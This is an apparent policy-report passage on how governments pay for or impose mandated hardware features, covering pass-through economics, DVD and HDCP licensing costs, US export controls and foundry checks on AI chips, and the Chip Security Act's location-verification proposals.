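Public payment is most justified for equipment that people already own, because they bought it before the rule existed and a condition on new sales does not affect it. But the offer needs a deadline. The television coupons expired after three months, and the end of analogue broadcasts gave viewers a reason to act. CALEA let carriers delay compliance indefinitely for their old switches. A fixed payment for each switch activated by a certain date, with a duty to comply afterwards, would probably have worked better.

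Having few suppliers makes public payment easier to administer but can make it more expensive. The FBI needed only five manufacturers to cover most of the network, but each was the only practical source of software for its own switches. A government paying for new firmware on AI chips already in data centres would have a similar problem, since it would generally need the chip's designer to supply the firmware. The government could protect itself by paying only if the supplier discloses its costs, and by holding back part of the money until the feature is in use.

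Telephone customers gained nothing obvious from a switch that police could tap, so carriers could not advertise the feature or charge extra for it. They still made most of their newer mobile switches compliant, even though the law generally made them responsible for the cost. The free software helped, so this does not show clearly what carriers would have done without public money. But it suggests that a feature's lack of appeal to buyers does not by itself justify public payment for it in new equipment, provided every competitor has to include it.

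The FCC came to a similar view about emergency calls from mobile phones. Its 1996 rules required carriers to tell emergency call centres where a caller was, but only once there was a way to reimburse them. In 1999 it dropped that condition for the carriers, which could recover their costs through their prices instead. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, FBI officials later complained that the FCC had used its enforcement powers for emergency location but not for wiretaps.

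## Paying through prices and licence fees

When the FCC dropped the reimbursement condition for emergency location, it expected carriers to recover the cost from their customers. Most manufacturers bound by a hardware mandate have to recover their costs the same way. The share they recover, called pass-through, depends partly on how strongly buyers and manufacturers respond to price changes.

### How the cost divides

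Economists measure these responses with elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which makers increase output when they receive 1 per cent more. In a competitive market where every maker bears the same extra cost per unit, the buyers' share of that cost is:

supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

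In an invented example, a device sells for $100, a required feature adds $4 to the cost of making it, the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1. Buyers pay 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of the added cost, so the price rises to $103. At that price they buy 3 per cent fewer devices. Makers keep $99 after paying for the feature, 1 per cent less than before, so they also supply 3 per cent fewer. At any other price, makers would supply more or fewer devices than buyers wanted. If the two elasticities were reversed, buyers would pay only $1 of the $4.

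In the textbook model of perfect competition, buyers pay the whole cost if makers can change their output without changing their cost per unit (Lofaro, 2010). Competition Bulletin (2013) explained that vigorous competition keeps prices close to costs, so firms that could not raise their prices when costs rose would make losses and want to leave the market. It cited a British inquiry into petrol retailing that found pass-through close to 100 per cent. But makers that cannot easily cut their output have to absorb more of the cost, however many rivals they have.

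A monopolist with a constant cost per unit and a straight-line demand curve passes on exactly half of any increase in that cost. Suppose nobody will pay $200 for its product, each $1 off that price brings in 1,000 buyers, and each unit costs $60 to make. Its most profitable price is halfway between $60 and $200, which is $130. If a new feature adds $4 to the unit cost, the most profitable price rises by $2, to $132. Sales fall from 70,000 units to 68,000, and profit falls from $4.9 million to about $4.6 million. Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, warned that real demand curves are rarely straight, so one half is only a rough guide.

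### Why it matters whether rivals pay too

RBB Economics, which reviewed the research for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, found that pass-through also depends on whether a cost affects one firm or the whole industry. A standard model in which a few makers each choose how much to produce, given what the others produce, shows why.

In this hypothetical model, four makers each sell 100,000 devices at $110, with a unit cost of $100. Each $1 increase in price reduces total sales by 10,000. The table gives the model's results for a feature that costs $4.

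| Who must add the feature | Price | Maker A's profit per unit | Maker A's sales | Each rival's profit per unit | Each rival's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $110.00 | $10.00 | 100,000 | $10.00 | 100,000 |
| All four makers | $113.20 | $9.20 | 92,000 | $9.20 | 92,000 |
| Only maker A | $110.80 | $6.80 | 68,000 | $10.80 | 108,000 |

If only maker A adds the feature, it recovers 80 cents of the $4 and loses almost a third of its sales, with three-quarters of the lost sales going to its rivals. If all four makers add it, each recovers $3.20 and keeps its quarter of the market. A maker therefore has much less reason to resist a cost that its rivals also bear.

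In practice, makers rarely face the same costs under the same rules, so a uniform mandate can still give some an advantage over others. Porsche would have had to redesign the electronics of its old petrol models to meet the European cybersecurity rules, while a rival with a newer design had less to change.

### What rear cameras cost

In 2008 Congress passed a law to reduce accidents in which drivers reverse over people they cannot see, many of them small children. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) implemented the law by expanding the area behind the car that drivers must be able to see. A camera appeared to be the only way for carmakers to comply.

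NHTSA's cost estimates fell while it was preparing the rule. In 2010 it expected a system to cost consumers $159 to $203 in a vehicle without a suitable screen and $58 to $88 in one that already had a screen, according to its parent, the Department of Transportation. By 2014 the estimates were $132 to $142 and $43 to $45, respectively, as GAO reported.

Naylor Network's *U.S. Plans Rearview Camera Mandate, Starting In 2016* reported NHTSA's estimate that 73 per cent of new vehicles would have rearview cameras by 2018 even without the rule. NHTSA therefore counted only the cost of equipping the rest, which it put at $546 million to $640 million for that year. With 16 million new vehicles a year, that is roughly $126 to $148 for each of the 4.3 million that would otherwise have lacked a camera. The rule thus cost the most for makers that had been leaving cameras out, and it removed any price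 advantage they had gained by doing so.

These figures are cost forecasts, and it is harder to tell how much buyers eventually paid. Carmakers had often sold the camera as part of an expensive package. The New York Times (2012) reported that buyers of the 2011 Honda CR-V who wanted a camera had to choose the top version, which came with a navigation system and cost $7,000 more than the basic car. When Honda redesigned the CR-V, it made the camera standard. Other makers, expecting the mandate, began to make cameras standard or sell them separately for a few hundred dollars, instead of including them in a $2,000 navigation package.

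The $7,000 also bought many other features, so it is a poor guide to the price of a camera. But the change probably helped buyers who wanted only a camera, while buyers who did not want one may have paid a little more. Sticker prices do not isolate these effects, because Honda changed the rest of the car at the same time. Taking a production car apart and pricing its components would not isolate them either, because that measures the maker's cost rather than the buyer's price.

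### Annual fees and the price of keys

A licence fee can be a fixed annual sum, a charge on each unit, or both. Oxera's *If you don't know, you can pass* explains that firms can be expected to pass on more of an industry-wide cost if it varies with output. A maker deciding whether to sell one more player has to count the per-unit charge, but it owes the annual fee either way. A fixed fee can still raise prices in the long run if it causes some makers to leave the market.

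The licence for DVD encryption is almost entirely a fixed cost. According to DVD CCA's *Content Scramble System (CSS)*, a company pays $15,500 a year for each category of licence it holds. Associate licences, for businesses such as assemblers and resellers, cost $5,200. Technical specifications cost $500 a set.

Licensees pay $15,000 a year for HDCP, which protects the picture on its way to the screen. They also have to buy sets of keys, and the price per set falls steeply with the size of the order. Under the 2024 agreement from Digital Content Protection, 10,000 sets cost $3,000, 100,000 cost $7,500 and a million cost $15,000.

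A company that makes 10,000 monitors a year would therefore pay $18,000, or $1.80 per monitor. One that makes a million would pay $30,000, or 3 cents each. The larger company can easily absorb 3 cents, but the smaller one may struggle to recover $1.80 when its main rivals pay almost nothing per monitor. The licensor, Digital Content Protection, says in *How is HDCP implemented?* that it does not charge per unit sold and cannot offer small companies a discount.

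The key prices on that page are a third lower than those in the agreement, apparently because the page predates an increase. Digital Content Protection's *Notice of HDCP 2.x Device Key Fee Increase* (2023) gave makers three months' warning of higher prices from March 2024. The agreement protects them better against other increases. The licensor may raise the annual fee only in line with its own costs, and its changes to the technical rules must not make HDCP materially more expensive or complicated to include. Makers have at least a year to comply with changes to those rules. Without these limits, a licensor could wait until makers depended on its technology and then charge them much more.

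One licence can also subsidize another. HDMI, the standard for the cable that commonly carries HDCP-protected video, has its own royalty. According to Symmetry Electronics' *What are the licensing costs associated with HDMI*, a maker that uses the HDMI logo pays 5 cents a unit, or 4 cents if the product also includes HDCP. On a million monitors, that saves $10,000, a third of the HDCP bill in the example above. The discount gives makers a small reward for adding a feature that mainly benefits the film studios.

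### Royalties on each player

Patents cost DVD makers far more than encryption did. In the early 2000s, makers owed royalties to three patent licensors, known as 3C, 6C and 1C. The 3C group, led by Philips, agreed with China's Ministry of Information Industry at the end of 2002 on $5 per player. DigiTimes reported that the ministry later negotiated this down to $3.50. The group added 50 cents per player for three to five years to recover unpaid past royalties. According to CDRinfo's *China negotiates lower DVD player royalties*, 6C charged $4 and 1C charged $1.

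At the reduced rate, patent royalties totalled $9 per player, including the 50 cents. A company making a million players a year would have owed about $9 million in royalties, compared with the $15,500 a year that DVD CCA now charges for the right to decrypt the discs.

Stereophile's *DVD-A Dollars and Cents* gave the 6C royalty as 4 per cent of the net selling price or $4, whichever was greater. The group also set a maximum of $8. A maker paid $6 on a $150 player, or 4 per cent, and $4 on a $50 player, or 8 per cent. The minimum applied to any player cheaper than $100, so the royalty took a growing share of the price as prices fell below that level.

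The same thing had happened with recordable CDs. In *A Tale of Two Standards*, the economist Flamm (2013) studied the patent pools for optical discs, after consulting on a lawsuit about the industry. The royalty on a recordable CD was 3 per cent of the price, with a minimum of 10 yen. In 1996, when a disc sold for about $7, makers paid the 3 per cent. By 2000 the price had fallen below 50 cents, and the 10-yen minimum amounted to an 18 per cent royalty.

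The owners of those patents also had an advantage as sellers of discs. They paid no royalty on discs that licensed factories made for them, while other sellers had to pay one. Flamm calculated that this made independent sellers' costs per disc about 22 per cent higher in 2000. As in the bottom row of the table, some makers bore a cost that others avoided, but here those who avoided it also collected the money. The number of independent disc makers then declined rapidly.

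The royalty on CD drives had been much lower, at 2 to 3 per cent of the price, and Flamm thought this had helped new companies to enter the market. The number of firms making optical drives rose from 2 in 1983 to about 65 in 1995. The average price of a CD drive fell from about $500 in 1988 to under $100 in 1995, though better technology and larger sales must also have contributed to this. The comparison suggests that a modest percentage royalty with no high minimum is less likely to drive out makers of cheap products.

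### How Chinese makers responded

Chinese companies won American customers with cheap DVD players, and at first most of them refused to pay the patent royalties, which they considered too high, according to CDRinfo. The patent owners then enforced their rights at the border, and customs officials in Europe impounded shipments from makers that had not paid. IEEE Spectrum's *Why China Wants Its Own Digital Video Standard* put the licences at about $9 per machine, nearly half the cost of making it, and reported that makers such as Shinco and Malata said such fees would destroy their DVD businesses.

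Other reports gave higher totals. Sound & Vision's *Chinese-region DVD?* put the royalties at $15 to $20 per player, when some basic Chinese models sold in American shops for under $75. The higher figures probably include licences from outside the three DVD groups. In 2006, for example, owners of patents on MPEG video compression were still pressing Chinese makers to pay, according to CDRinfo's *MPEG Royalty Fees Puzzle Chinese DVD Player Manufacturers* (2006).

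About 50 Chinese companies eventually agreed to pay 6C for the players they exported, according to Design & Reuse's *DVD licensing group adds audio player, recorder patents*. But prices kept falling. By November 2004 the royalties had wiped out the profit on ordinary players, and Shinco and Malata had stopped exporting them, according to CDRinfo's *Respecting IP law frustrates makers of DVD players in China* (2004). They exported portable players instead, presumably because these sold at higher prices.

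If every maker had paid the same royalty, competition should have pushed most of it into the price of a player. But a company that started to pay had to compete with others that did not. Two makers, Wuxi Multimedia and Orient Power, also sued the 3C group of licensors, alleging that it charged Chinese makers more than American ones, according to The Register (2005). They demanded their royalties back, three times that amount in damages, and a ruling that the patent pool was invalid.

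The Chinese industry also tried to get around the patents by creating its own disc format. In January 2001 makers threatened to introduce the Advanced Video Disk, which foreign companies would have had to license for products they sold in China. CDRinfo's *China threatens rival spec to dodge DVD royalties* (2001) quoted industry sources outside the mainland who suspected the threat was a bargaining ploy. CDRinfo's *EVD* reports that China had earlier developed Super Video CD, a format that let Chinese makers avoid royalties on the Video CD.

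A later format, the Enhanced Versatile Disc (EVD), got further. *Challenging Royalty Fees*, an article on the website of China's patent office, CNIPA, suggested that EVD players could replace DVD players. But Computerworld's *China readies DVD rival format push* noted that no players had appeared in shops months after makers first promoted EVD in 2003. It expected foreign film companies to be hard to persuade. A consultant told Computerworld that if Chinese makers switched completely, they would lose both the Chinese and the world market to makers elsewhere.

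EVD could replace the patented technology in the player, but it still needed films. China could support the format at home, as it had supported its own Wi-Fi security standard, but it could not make Hollywood release discs for it.

The patent groups eventually lowered their royalties, but many years after Shinco and Malata had stopped exporting ordinary players. 6C charged a flat $2 per player from 2011 (CDRinfo's *New DVD6C Announces New Licensing Program Includes Reduced Royalty Rates*), then $1.75, and then $1.50 from January 2018 (CDRinfo's *DVD6C Lowers Royalty Fees for DVD Players* (2017)). One-Red halved its royalty from $2.80 to $1.40 in October 2016 (StorageNewsletter's *One-Red Reduced Royalty Rates and Paid-Up Licenses for DVD Licensing Programs*). Both groups reserved these last reductions for licensees that were up to date with their payments, which gave makers a reason to keep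 paying.

### A levy on digital recorders

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 combined a required feature with a levy set by Congress. Digital audio recorders for American consumers had to contain the Serial Copy Management System, a circuit that let people copy an original recording but not copy the copy. Makers and importers also had to pay a percentage of each recorder's price, with a minimum and a maximum, and the money went to the music industry. Like the 6C royalty, such a levy takes a larger share of the price of a cheap machine than of an expensive one.

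Digital tape recorders never became common in American homes. The levy may have put off some buyers, but the machines were also expensive, and people could soon copy music on computers instead. The Act mostly did not cover computers, so neither the circuit nor the levy applied when home copying moved to them.

### Who paid and who gained

Car buyers probably paid much of the cost of rear cameras, but many also benefited from them. Drivers who back over someone often hit a member of their own family, so a camera may protect the buyer's child as well as other people's. This benefit to buyers made the cost easier for carmakers to recover, and most carmakers were adding cameras before the law required them.

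Copy protection gave buyers of players and monitors no direct benefit except access to films that the studios might otherwise have withheld. The studios gained most from it. Makers accepted the cost because their competitors paid it too and because it came to only a few cents per device for a large company. Small companies paid far more per device. Many American shops similarly complained that they were buying chip-card terminals largely to reduce the banks' losses.

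The owners of the DVD patents gained more directly, because they received the royalties. Chinese makers paid them out of thin profits, and buyers paid the part that was passed on in shop prices, although players still became much cheaper. A government that requires a patented feature could create the same problem if it lets the patent owner set the royalty. It could instead cap the royalty in the mandate and set it as a plain percentage of the product's price, so that it does not take a larger share as the price falls.

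## How US export licences and foundry checks bind AI chip designers

Most companies that design AI chips have them made by a foundry, a contract chip manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). An outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) may then package and test the chips. US export controls require foundries and OSATs to check whose chips they are handling. A designer that fails the check can lose access to the factory, even if it never meant to sell its chips.

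Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides whether to grant licences.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS decides which chips to control by what they can do, so the same limits apply to Nvidia, Google and a start-up nobody has heard of. The category for AI accelerators is 3A090, and its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

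TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying that speed by 16 gives almost the same TPP. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. TPP excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for tables containing many zeros.

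A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the category, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 8, so BIS would control it under 3A090.a even though its TPP is below 4,800.

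BIS introduced the density test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised controls from a year earlier. The original controls also included a test of how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. BIS then dropped that test. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS added the density test partly to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

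The category excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. This exempts most gaming cards, but not the most powerful ones.

### Why the rules reach chips made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or tools. The goods need not contain any American parts, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains.

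US export controls can apply to an accelerator that a British company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if the chip never enters the United States. The designer probably used American design software, and TSMC certainly uses American machines, so the controls apply if the chip meets the 3A090 limits. Mounting the chip on a Taiwanese circuit board or in a Taiwanese server doesn't change this.

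Whether a shipment of such a chip needs a licence depends on its destination and recipient. Under the 2023 rules, BIS generally refused licences for China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and generally granted them for a second group of countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

The licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Singapore. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance that repeats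 this rule.

### Limits on renting out computing power

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China. Smugglers probably also took some of the chips into China.

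BIS responded to this with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and public comments are due by 19 January 2027. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

A supplier now needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the threshold equals about 758 chips, or roughly 95 eight-chip servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relayed a similar estimate of 750 chips.

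An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work among several sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

Most market-access conditions apply when somebody sells or imports a product, but this one can apply years after the sale. If a Norwegian data centre buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary, it first needs a licence from BIS. A supplier that ships the chips without a licence has to warn the data centre of this requirement when it ships them.

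Suppliers must also find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country owns or controls them. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a supplier gains little by not asking. If the data centre will not answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The requirement also applies when a non-Chinese customer uses the computing power to train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

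BIS will decide on applications case by case. Data centres that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if someone files a report with BIS.

### Five more countries, and the end of a worldwide rule

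The November rule also requires a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

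In the five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The report must name the parties and their parents, and give the product, quantity and TPP. An American cloud company can therefore bring accelerators into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

The same document repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued under the Biden administration in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. BIS never enforced it, and announced in May 2025 that it would not do so, after companies and allied governments had protested.

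Under the Diffusion Rule, since repealed, almost every foreign sale of an advanced accelerator would have needed either a licence or an exemption with conditions, and BIS could have made a security feature one of those conditions. Today a German company buying accelerators for a data centre in Germany generally needs no licence, so BIS has no licence to withhold from chips that lack the feature. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

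### What a foundry has to check

A foundry sees a design and a customer's name but may not know what the chip is for or who is behind the order. According to press reports in late 2024, a chip that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof. When a foundry or OSAT wants to export an advanced logic chip, BIS now presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centres. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that "advanced" covers chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, and chips with non-planar transistors. That includes modern phone processors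 as well as accelerators, so manufacturers need a way to rebut the presumption for harmless chips.

The 2025 rule set out three ways to avoid the presumption. The simplest is for the designer to be "approved" or "authorized", in which case the presumption does not apply. Otherwise, the foundry can package the chip itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries and attest to its characteristics. Alternatively, an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) on a BIS list can package the chip and make the attestation.

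The attestation mainly covers the chip's transistor count, which must normally be below 30 billion; the H100 has 80 billion. The foundry can estimate the count from the chip's area and manufacturing process, so it does not have to trust the customer's performance claims.

An approved designer is one that BIS has put on a published list. The first version included Nvidia and AMD, as well as Alphabet and Amazon, which design in-house chips.

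An authorized designer has its headquarters in a country that BIS trusts but is not on the list. According to Holland & Knight, the qualifying places are Taiwan and the countries in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which include Britain, Japan and South Korea. Israel does not qualify. Foundries must send BIS quarterly reports on the controlled chips they make for authorized designers, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*.

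This second status is temporary. In April 2026 BIS (2026) moved the deadline for applying to become an approved designer to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. A designer that never applies will probably lose its authorized status. Applicants will need a decision from BIS by about mid-2027, unless BIS postpones the deadline again.

The November 2026 rule tightened the system in two ways (National Law Review, 2026). A foundry or OSAT now needs a licence to export a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The rule also removed the two attestation routes for designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in the five newly controlled countries or Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Those groups include China and many other countries that already needed licences.

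| Designer | Advanced chip with few transistors | Chip that meets the 3A090.a limits |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | No extra licence | No extra licence |
| Authorized | No extra licence | No extra licence, but the foundry reports to BIS |
| Neither, with no link to a restricted country | Foundry or listed OSAT can attest | Licence for every destination |
| Neither, located or with a parent in a restricted country | Licence generally needed | Licence for every destination |

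The table shows only what the designer's status adds to the ordinary licensing rules. A foundry making chips for Nvidia still needs a licence under those rules to ship them to China.

A start-up in Singapore might design a camera chip with 10 billion transistors. In October 2026, a listed chip-packaging company (OSAT) could have packaged the chip and attested that it was too small to be a data-centre accelerator. Now the start-up generally has to get approval from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or its manufacturers have to get a licence, even though nobody would train an AI model on a camera chip.

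Manufacturers may lose business as a result. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reported fears that the change would hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean OSATs, which could use the attestation route to handle orders from third countries quickly. According to the article, the change was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad. Checking who owns a company might expose it as a shell, which transistor counts alone would not do.

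### An approval list for designers

Under BIS's rules, a designer of powerful chips needs a licence unless it is approved or authorized, whereas the FCC's Covered List names the companies it bars. A dishonest maker of truck logging devices could return to the official register under a new name, but a new shell company gets nothing from BIS until it has explained who it is. This also delays honest start-ups, which have to wait for a decision. Israeli designers had no transition period unless BIS had already approved them.

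US export licences and foundry checks also affect companies that never sell a chip. Google's TPUs mostly escape the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but Google still needs a foundry to make them. When that foundry is in Taiwan, the chips leave the factory as exports. A chip made, packaged and used entirely within the United States would fall outside the foundry checks.

European type approval examines the product, whereas the BIS list of approved designers mainly concerns the company. BIS asks who designed the chip, who owns the designer and, for some chips, how powerful the chip is. It does not currently require any security feature, so an approved designer can leave out location verification, for instance, and stay on the list. BIS could try to make such a feature a condition of approval, and losing approval would be a serious threat because a company without a foundry cannot make its chips.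 But BIS wrote the existing rules to identify customers, and requiring a particular circuit or piece of firmware would go well beyond them.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Foundry checks work only if the foundry cooperates. Huawei can have its Ascend accelerators made in China, where foundries have little reason to turn away a large domestic customer that lacks BIS approval.

In May 2025 BIS therefore targeted the chips' users. It issued guidance naming the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and argued that Huawei had probably designed them with American software or had them made with American equipment. If so, the foreign direct product rule applied to them, and somebody had probably broken it by making or supplying them without a licence. US rules forbid anyone to buy, use, finance or service goods knowing that such a violation has occurred, so a data centre in Malaysia that installed Ascend chips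 could face American penalties.

BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke US export controls. It soon replaced this with a milder warning about the risks of using them, but kept the legal argument in the guidance itself. China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the US measures might be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries could then face a penalty whether or not it followed the US measures.

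The guidance gives foreign buyers a reason to avoid Ascend chips, but Huawei cannot comply by changing them. BIS has almost no means of enforcing the guidance within China, where Huawei sells most of these chips.

### The terms for selling H200s to China

BIS has come closest to setting conditions on a particular product with the Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a policy of generally refusing licences for such chips with case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

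An applicant must show that enough of the chips remain available in the United States. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers. The seller must check the buyer and guard against unauthorized remote access, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) notes that the policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States before going to China.

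These terms resemble type approval more closely than the foundry rules do, because they include a technical limit and an outside test. But the test confirms only that the chip is no more powerful than the maker claims, and the licence does not require a security feature. BIS could add that requirement without changing the rules for chips sold elsewhere. A maker would then have to decide whether its sales to China justified adding the feature.

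The H200's later history suggests that licence conditions might not bind chip designers, because they have no hold over a company that has stopped using the licence. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products for which Nvidia held American licences, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping some chips to China, including the H200.

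### Objections from the industry

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that banning all chip sales to China would push the country to develop its own chip industry. He accepted some limits for national security but argued that American companies should compete within them. In his view, the United States gains influence when Chinese customers rely on American chips, and a ban would give Huawei a chance to supply those customers instead.

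Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied to this kind of argument in January 2026, writing that China was determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another" and that selling it chips would only help it in the meantime. Both men have commercial interests, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use the chips. China's restrictions on buying the H200 support Amodei's claim that the country does not intend to depend on imported chips, but they are weaker evidence about whether sales would speed up or slow down its own chipmakers.

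Lawyers have questioned whether BIS had the power to adopt the remote-access part of the November rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) pointed out that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. Companies could argue from that support that BIS lacks the authority without the bill. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" on shipments to Chinese companies.

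The sharpest complaints are about BIS's claim that its 2023 ban on supplying chips "for an entity" based in China has always covered some data centres abroad, such as one where a Chinese company remotely used more than half the computing power. BIS told companies that had broken the ban to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objected that the 2023 text did not expressly cover such data centres, and Morrison Foerster called the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

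BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the agency relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for permission to do so. In its announcement, BIS (2026) unusually described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

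The foundry checks are probably easier to defend in court than the limits on renting, because a finished chip leaving a factory in Taiwan is a shipment of goods, which export controls have always covered.

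## Requiring location verification: the Chip Security Act, Nvidia's tool and the cost

US export rules control who may receive an advanced AI chip, but they do not require the chip to contain anything that would show where it goes afterwards. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some way of checking that exported chips have not reached China or another forbidden destination. It is the closest thing the United States has to a hardware mandate for AI chips, although a company could comply without changing its chips.

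Supporters want the bill because smugglers have evaded the export rules on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that by the end of 2025 smugglers had sent China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so the higher figures depend on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

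### How the bill has changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), a page by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* records. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

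| | Original, May 2025 | House drafts, July and August 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered products | Chips and computers in export categories 3A090, 4A090 and related ones | The same, but only if marketed for AI data centres | Advanced AI chips | Categories 3A090, 4A090 and related ones, but only data-centre products |
| First deadline after enactment | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
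| Accepted methods | Location verification, with no list of methods | Site audits, company certifications, signals to trusted servers, or others that Commerce accepts | Much the same list | Much the same list |
| Reports to the government | Licence holders report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The same | Required when a check cannot confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden place | Commerce may require such reports |
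| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, consulting State, Defense and Energy | The same, after a public assessment |

The original bill required chips to be "outfitted with" a security mechanism before export. The July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), changed this to "secured by", which does not require anything to be fitted to the chips. Under the new wording, an auditor can secure chips by visiting a data centre and counting them.

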